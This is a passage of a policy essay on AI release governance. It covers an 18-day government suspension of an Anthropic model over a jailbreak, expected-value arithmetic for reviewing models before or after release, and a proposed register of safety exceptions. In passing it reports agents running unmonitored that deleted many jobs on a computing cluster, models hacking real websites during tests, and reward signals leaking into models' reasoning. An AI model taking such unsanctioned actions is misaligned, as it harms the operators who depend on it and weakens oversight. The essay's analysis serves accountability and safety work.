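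Partners acted quickly. At 01:26 UTC on 13 June, about four hours after the directive, Amazon's cloud service posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to a copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The notice doesn't show exactly when the last customer lost access. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day and kept the other Claude models running (GitHub, 2026).

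The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Bove (2026) confirmed the return in Fortune's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic had promised only to restore the model on partners' clouds as quickly as possible, but Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) shows it working on Amazon's service on the first day.

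Users lost the new model but could still use older ones such as Opus 4.8. In *Total Recall*, the business consultancy Forrester thought it unlikely that companies had suffered much. Most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products, because it was only three days old. Forrester expected a later suspension to be more disruptive.

It is much less clear whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had a product to defend, but it named the models, so anyone with access to them and the Amazon report could repeat the test. If Anthropic is right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to another model, at least for the technique that prompted the order.

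The model came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often, so users got back a slightly less useful product, a lasting loss that the 18-day figure doesn't include.

In its June statement, Anthropic objected that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a strong objection, because every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses of this kind.

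In the government's defence, suspending a model on a developer's own servers can be reversed. It makes some sense to suspend first and investigate afterwards if the possible harm is severe and few customers depend on the model yet. But the government could have told Anthropic what the concern was, and a narrower order might have let most customers keep working.

Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Such a scale would help a government decide whether to order a withdrawal, although the companies drafting it make the products it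 would be used to judge.

### What a later review is worth

Suppose Northfell launches N5 and finishes the review five weeks later. It expects people to use the model for 26 weeks, so 21 remain. The harm that the later review can be expected to avoid is:

probability of a flaw × chance of finding it × share of harm that withdrawal stops × weekly harm × weeks left

Northfell thinks there is a 5% chance that N5 has a serious flaw, and that the review would find such a flaw 80% of the time. A flawed N5 would cause 10 units of harm a week, and withdrawing it would stop 90% of that harm.

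0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 × 21 = 7.56 units

If Northfell does the same review before launch, nobody has the model yet, so it can avoid all the harm from any flaw it finds:

0.05 × 0.8 × 10 × 26 = 10.4 units

Finishing the review before release prevents 2.84 more units of harm than finishing it five weeks after. Two of those units come from customers using an unreviewed model during the five weeks, and the other 0.84 from harm that continues after the model is withdrawn. Reviewing first is worthwhile if the loss from a five-week delay is less than 2.84 units, or about 0.57 units a week.

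This is a fairly low limit. If N5 is useful to a lot of people and its likely flaws are mild, launching first and reviewing afterwards could be the better choice. The answer changes with the kind of release, because withdrawal stops less of the harm when others hold the model. The shares in this table are guesses, but the difference between the rows is large enough to survive a good deal of error:

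| Kind of release | Share stopped | Avoided by later review | Extra avoided by reviewing first | Highest weekly delay cost worth paying |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Served by the developer | 0.9 | 7.56 | 2.84 | 0.57 |
| Hosted by partners | 0.8 | 6.72 | 3.68 | 0.74 |
| Downloadable weights | 0.02 | 0.17 | 10.23 | 2.05 |

Once a model's weights can be downloaded, withdrawing it after a later review prevents almost no harm. Delaying the release is therefore worth about 3.6 times as much to Northfell as it would be if Northfell served the model itself. Having partners host the model makes much less difference, provided they respond to a request within hours, as Amazon and GitHub did in June.

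The formula assumes that harm occurs evenly over time. If attackers rush to use N5 before Northfell notices the flaw, half of the 260 units of harm might occur in the first five weeks. The later review would then prevent only 4.68 units, while the review before launch would still prevent 10.4. Withdrawal helps against a single catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, only if it happens before the attacker has what he needs.

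The share that withdrawal stops is also smaller if attackers can switch to another model, as Anthropic's tests suggest they could have in June. Developers have an incentive to overuse this argument, since they can nearly always point to another model that is almost as capable. A fair comparison has to cover the same task and include the skill and time the attacker would need with the other model.

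### Irreversible decisions

The formula compares two dates for the same review. It leaves out the value of being able to change one's mind, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. An owner who preserves the area can still develop it later, but an owner who develops it can't restore it after learning that it was worth more untouched.

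Arrow and Fisher showed that a decision-maker should adjust the expected benefits of an irreversible choice downward to account for the option it removes, even if they care only about the average result. Quasi-option value is the economists' term for the value of keeping a choice open in order to act on later information.

Suppose that publishing N5's weights would bring 100 units of benefit if the model is sound and do 1,000 units of net harm if it has a serious flaw. At a 5% chance of a flaw, publishing today has an expected value of 45 units (0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000). A manager who looked only at that figure would publish.

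Northfell could instead serve the model from its own servers for eight weeks while it finishes the review. Suppose waiting loses 10 of the 100 units of benefit if the model is sound, and the review has the usual 80% chance of finding a flaw. Leaving aside what happens during those eight weeks, the expected value is 75.5 units (0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000). Northfell could lose up to 42 of the 100 units by waiting and still do better than by publishing today.

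All of this gain depends on Northfell being willing to keep the weights private if the review finds a flaw. If Northfell will publish whatever the review finds, waiting has an expected value of 35.5 units, less than publishing immediately, because the delay loses value and the review can't change the decision.

Mistral's promise to publish by the end of October is therefore slightly worrying, because naming a date before security tests are finished makes it more embarrassing to act on a bad result. Mistral might well have broken the promise if the tests had gone badly, and missing the planned date by two days suggests that the schedule was somewhat flexible. But as far as the press coverage shows, it did not publicly say which test results would have made it keep the weights private.

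Waiting also has to produce information, so under this argument an eight-week delay in which nobody tests N5 has no value. Keeping the weights private can itself do permanent harm, for example if a hospital suffers an attack that a better defensive tool would have prevented. But this harm usually builds up week by week, and Northfell can stop it at any time by publishing, whereas it has no similar way to stop the harm from weights it has already published.

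Some facts about a model emerge only after the developer releases its weights, because outside researchers can then examine and alter the model in ways the developer's servers don't allow. They may find faults the developer missed. These findings come too late for that release, but the developer can use them for the next one.

### What a later review is still good for

A later review can lead to restrictions short of withdrawal. Northfell might add a filter, switch off a tool or limit the model to vetted customers. Staged access is easiest to restore if the developer used it at launch and still has a list of trusted users. Anthropic developed its new classifier for Fable 5 in response to a fault discovered after release, and has opened a programme for researchers to submit further jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

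A developer can also use the review to warn people. Suppose that N5's weights are public and the review finds that the model is good at breaking into one type of industrial controller. Northfell can't take the model back, but it can tell the manufacturer and the factories that use the device. If that prevents 10% of the remaining harm, the warning is worth 0.84 units (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 × 21), which is small but five times what withdrawal would achieve.

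Northfell could also publish corrected weights. Careful users would probably switch to them, and so would companies that host the model for others. An attacker would keep the old version, so the correction would help more with faults that hurt the user, such as unreliable code, than with abilities that help someone attack other people.

The largest benefit of a review may come from fixing the next model. If N6 would have inherited N5's flaw and the review of N5 leads Northfell to remove it before N6 is released, N6's users are spared the full 26 weeks of harm. On the same assumptions, that is worth 10.4 units, or 5.2 if N6 had only a 50% chance of inheriting the flaw. This is a good reason to finish a review of open weights even though withdrawing them no longer works. It is also a reason to finish late reports, even on models the developer has already replaced.

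None of these uses justifies launching early. If Northfell had done the review before launch, it would have had the same information for N6 and could have given the same warning.

### Why withdrawal is less likely than the formula assumes

When a review finds a flaw, someone has to decide whether to withdraw the model, usually at a company that earns money from it and whose customers have begun to rely on it. The formula leaves out this decision because it assumes that withdrawal is automatic.

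When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which it considered the weaker model, from ChatGPT. Users complained, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and they persuaded OpenAI to bring it back. OpenAI retired GPT-4o again in February 2026, according to Blockchain News. The first removal was not prompted by a safety finding, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would have restored a model with a dangerous fault.

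In April OpenAI removed a version that many people were mocking, which was much easier than its attempt in August to remove one that many people loved. Users may like a model partly because of its faults. The trial before the April update suggested that people enjoyed flattery, for example, and a model that never refuses would probably be popular too.

Business customers depend on a model in a more practical way, because they plan their own products around its retirement dates. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists an end of life for the model no earlier than 9 June 2027, with a "legacy" period of at least six months. The June order overrode this schedule three days after launch, which shows that the schedule is no guarantee. But a developer that broke the schedule without such an order would have to explain its decision to those customers.

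Both fast withdrawals also happened under unusually favourable conditions. The GPT-4o update was a few days old and had an obvious replacement. Fable 5 was three days old, and Anthropic withdrew it because the law required it to, while arguing the order was a mistake. Neither case is much evidence that a developer would voluntarily withdraw its best-selling model after five months because of a disputed test result.

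The formula can include this reluctance as one more factor. If there is a 50% chance that Northfell would withdraw N5 after finding the flaw, the later review avoids 3.78 units instead of 7.56. That chance probably falls as customers build more on the model. If Northfell finishes the review in week 13 and the chance of withdrawal has fallen to 30% by then, the review avoids only 1.4 units.

A milder response may then do more good. Suppose Northfell is certain to add a filter that stops 60% of the harm, because the filter annoys few customers. The filter avoids 5.04 units of harm, more than a withdrawal with only an even chance of happening would avoid on average. But a company may choose the filter because it is easy and overestimate how much harm it stops.

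Northfell can make withdrawal more likely by preparing for it before launch. It can keep the previous version running, practise switching back to it, and require partners by contract to remove a model within hours of a request. It should also be able to cut off a single country or function. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for Americans because it couldn't tell them apart from other users. Most usefully, Northfell can write down which finding would lead to withdrawal and name the person who decides, before there are customers whom a withdrawal would disappoint.

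## What an exception register for AI releases would show

No major AI developer seems to publish an exception register like a bank's. Parts of one exist in Anthropic's reports on its own compliance and in lists kept by outsiders.

### Anthropic's record of its lapses

Anthropic found the four lapses it published in October 2024 through a one-off review. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously. The company must investigate, document its findings and update the board every quarter, including on reports that prove unfounded. If a breach is real and creates a material safety risk, Anthropic tells the board promptly and "may" tell the public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good.

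The public learns about most lapses from the Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each must cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed much more serious failures than the 2024 list did.

Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for the contractors who give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear misuse, but concluded that similar faults were now more likely. It also raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

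The gap began in the month Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, whose release depended on those filters. A register would have listed the filters as the control for Opus 4, and that entry would have been wrong for 50,000 people. The register would have helped only if it also covered the internal-use setting and gave that setting an owner and an expiry date. Whoever had to renew the setting might then have noticed that outside contractors were using it.

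Old instructions caused another failure. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out when an agent deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the deletion was accidental but has no monitoring record to confirm it. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

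All this is still largely self-reported, as GovAI noted of Risk Reports in general, but outside review can catch errors. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it.

### What outside trackers record

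The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index compares eight companies' tests for biological, cyber and other risks, using one model from each. For DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, every entry is "Not Mentioned", so the index doesn't show whether the developers ran the tests.

Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns 28 model cards from nine developers into trading cards for comparison. It includes Grok 4.6, which suggests that xAI has published a card for that model since its August launch. But the collection dates each model only by month, so it doesn't show how late the card was, and it can't include models that never had a card.

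Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a wider index, scores the company's disclosures item by item, starting with how it acquires training data. Trackers like this measure disclosure, so readers can learn little from them about who approved a gap or when the company was supposed to close it.

### A register built from public records

The table covers thirteen releases. Some involved exceptions or disputed exceptions, and others were conditional approvals, which also need an end date. A question mark means public documents and press coverage do not seem to give the answer. "None planned" counts as an answer. The approver is the person or body in charge under the company's own rules.

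| Release | Gap | Approver | Control | Due | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | No model card at launch | Google's Responsibility and Safety Council | Some limits on use | ? | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No safety report | OpenAI leadership | ? | None planned | None planned |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Threshold evaluation unfinished | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 safeguards | ? | ? |
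| Grok 4, July 2025 | No model card at launch | ? | ? | ? | 20 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology level uncertain | OpenAI leadership | High safeguards | ? | ? |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards for internal use (disputed) | OpenAI leadership | Monitoring after the fact | ? | ? |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | No published tests of the Pro version | OpenAI leadership | Existing filters | ? | ? |
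| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Safeguards for public release not ready | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Security partners only | ? | 9 June 2026 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio's tests not yet repeated on the released version | OpenAI leadership | High safeguards | ? | ? |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 2026 | ? | OpenAI leadership, at the US government's request | Trusted partners only | ? | July 2026 |
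| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | No model card at launch | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Biology level uncertain | OpenAI leadership | High safeguards | ? | ? |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Cyber guardrails still being adjusted | ? | Some security partners only | ? | 13 October 2026 |

Of the 65 cells after the release names, 26 (40%) are question marks. Twelve are for due dates, seven for closing dates, three for approvers and three for controls. The last is for the gap in the GPT-5.6 entry, because the government didn't explain in its request which risk the limit addressed.

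This count favors the companies. The rules show who had authority over a release, but not that this person or body knew about the gap and accepted it. If the approver column required evidence of that, it would probably be empty, and the total would rise to 36 cells, or 55%. But the table includes these releases because something about them was late, uncertain or disputed, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI releases in general.

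The missing due dates are the biggest problem. A company may have set a date and kept it private, or it may never have set one, in which case the work can't become overdue.

### Which figures are already available

| Figure | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Days from release to safety report | Public dates |
| Share of releases with a report at launch | Public dates |
| Length of a restricted release | Public dates |
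| Share of tests run on the released version | System cards that identify each checkpoint |
| Share of exceptions overdue | The company's due dates |
| Number of renewals | The company's records |
| Share of requests refused | The company's records |

Google took 22 days to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its restricted release of Argon lasted 13 days. A link in the Future of Life Institute's index dates the Grok 4 card to 20 August 2025, about six weeks after launch. An average of these figures would mislead because it would leave out cases that were never resolved. The question about Opus 4 may have been open for 18 months.

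A record of refusals would be especially useful. Suppose Northfell and a rival each have 30 open exceptions, but Northfell's managers refused 10 of 40 requests and the rival's refused none of 30. The rival's approval process may be a formality, or its staff may ask only when they have a good case. Its board should find out which. Outsiders hear about a refusal only if the company announces it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

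### What an entry should contain, and who should see it

An entry should open when staff first use a model for real work, because a register limited to public releases would leave out models that never launch publicly. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that appears more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Next Web reports that Model 2 has not been through the full set of pre-deployment tests.

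The following is a reasonable minimum:

| Field | Board | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and exact checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing step, and the rule as worded that day | Yes | Yes | In general terms if details would help attackers |
| Whether the work is undone, unpublished or overridden | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reason for going ahead | Yes | Yes | Summary |
| Owner and approver | Names | Names | Job titles |
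| Advice against approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Controls, with start dates and test results | Yes | Yes | Kind of control |
| Who could be harmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Due date, renewals and closing date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence for closure | Yes | Yes | Summary |
| Requests refused | Yes | Yes | Yearly count |

The entry should include any advice against approval because disagreement can easily go unrecorded. According to The Next Web, senior people at Anthropic disagreed over whether to raise the misalignment rating in the August report. The public knows this only because Anthropic published a review of the draft by its own model, Mythos 5, and the review mentioned the dispute.

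An AI release register needs a field for who could be harmed more than a bank's register does. JPMorgan lost $6 billion of its own money, which gave its board a strong reason to want a working register. Much of the harm from an AI release would fall on people outside the company, so Northfell's board could serve the company's interests and still leave a dangerous exception open.

For this reason, a regulator should see each entry when it opens, without having to ask. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked real websites during tests, for example, Rep. Casar's office wrote a follow-up letter asking which incidents the company had disclosed to any government body, any affected party or the public. Large developers already send California regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and they could attach their open exceptions.

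### Would a register make exceptions routine?

If staff can go ahead by filling in a form, they may stop treating an exception as unusual. Anthropic's records give this worry some support. During training, the calculation of rewards accidentally took in the models' written reasoning, which can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the estimated share of training episodes affected:

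| Model | Share affected |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all sources of this leak, then found more. Documenting the fault didn't prevent it from recurring. But the record lets people see that it is the same fault each time, which is a reason to distrust Anthropic's next claim to have fixed it.

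An open exception should also have commercial consequences for the company. Tarn's lending team could not apply an overdue model to newly purchased loans. Northfell could similarly stop accepting new customers for N5 while an entry is overdue, so that the sales staff also want the work finished.

A company can break its own rules with or without a register. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the point of Anthropic's old safety levels was to make the company do what it had promised or at least admit that it hadn't. A register would make that admission harder to avoid.

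### Would publication help attackers?

A public exception register could help attackers. If Northfell announced that its filter ignored uploaded images, attackers would start uploading images. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept the specific ways to disable its internal monitoring out of its public Risk Report so that they wouldn't end up in search engines and training data.

Most of an entry is much less sensitive than that. Northfell could publish that one biology safeguard is incomplete and due by June, then describe the fault after fixing it. Anthropic did something similar with the contractor filters, disclosing the gap four months after it ended. Anthropic also shows where it has redacted a report. Readers know, for example, that six of the ten security controls it lists have caveats, but not which six.

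Companies can overuse this argument, because it is easy to call a fact sensitive when it is embarrassing rather than dangerous. Mythos 5's review of the August report criticised Anthropic for removing an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, and suggested that Anthropic could have described it more abstractly. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. But a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent reviewer, and a regulator with the full register could judge such redactions better.

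### Could a company define its exceptions away?

This is the most serious of the three objections, because developers write their own rules. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Opus 4 without meeting a requirement it had committed to in 2023 and later changed. The company's version history did not highlight the change, although a linked document showed it. A register based only on the current rules would not have recorded this.

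Mowshowitz expects that when a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, developers will change the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a release is pending.

A register can avoid some of this by requiring every developer to answer the same questions about every release. Did the safety report come out with the model? Did the final tests use the released version? Were the results clear? Was every safeguard the company relied on working? Northfell would have to answer all four even if its framework permitted every gap. Northfell should also record any rule it relaxed in the 90 days before a release, and whether the model would have passed under the old wording.

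Anthropic's policy already contains another useful standard. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to that description or report noteworthy departures from it. This standard compares the company's conduct with its latest public description of that conduct, so it still applies if the company rewords a threshold. Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy, so the regulator should get the complete list.
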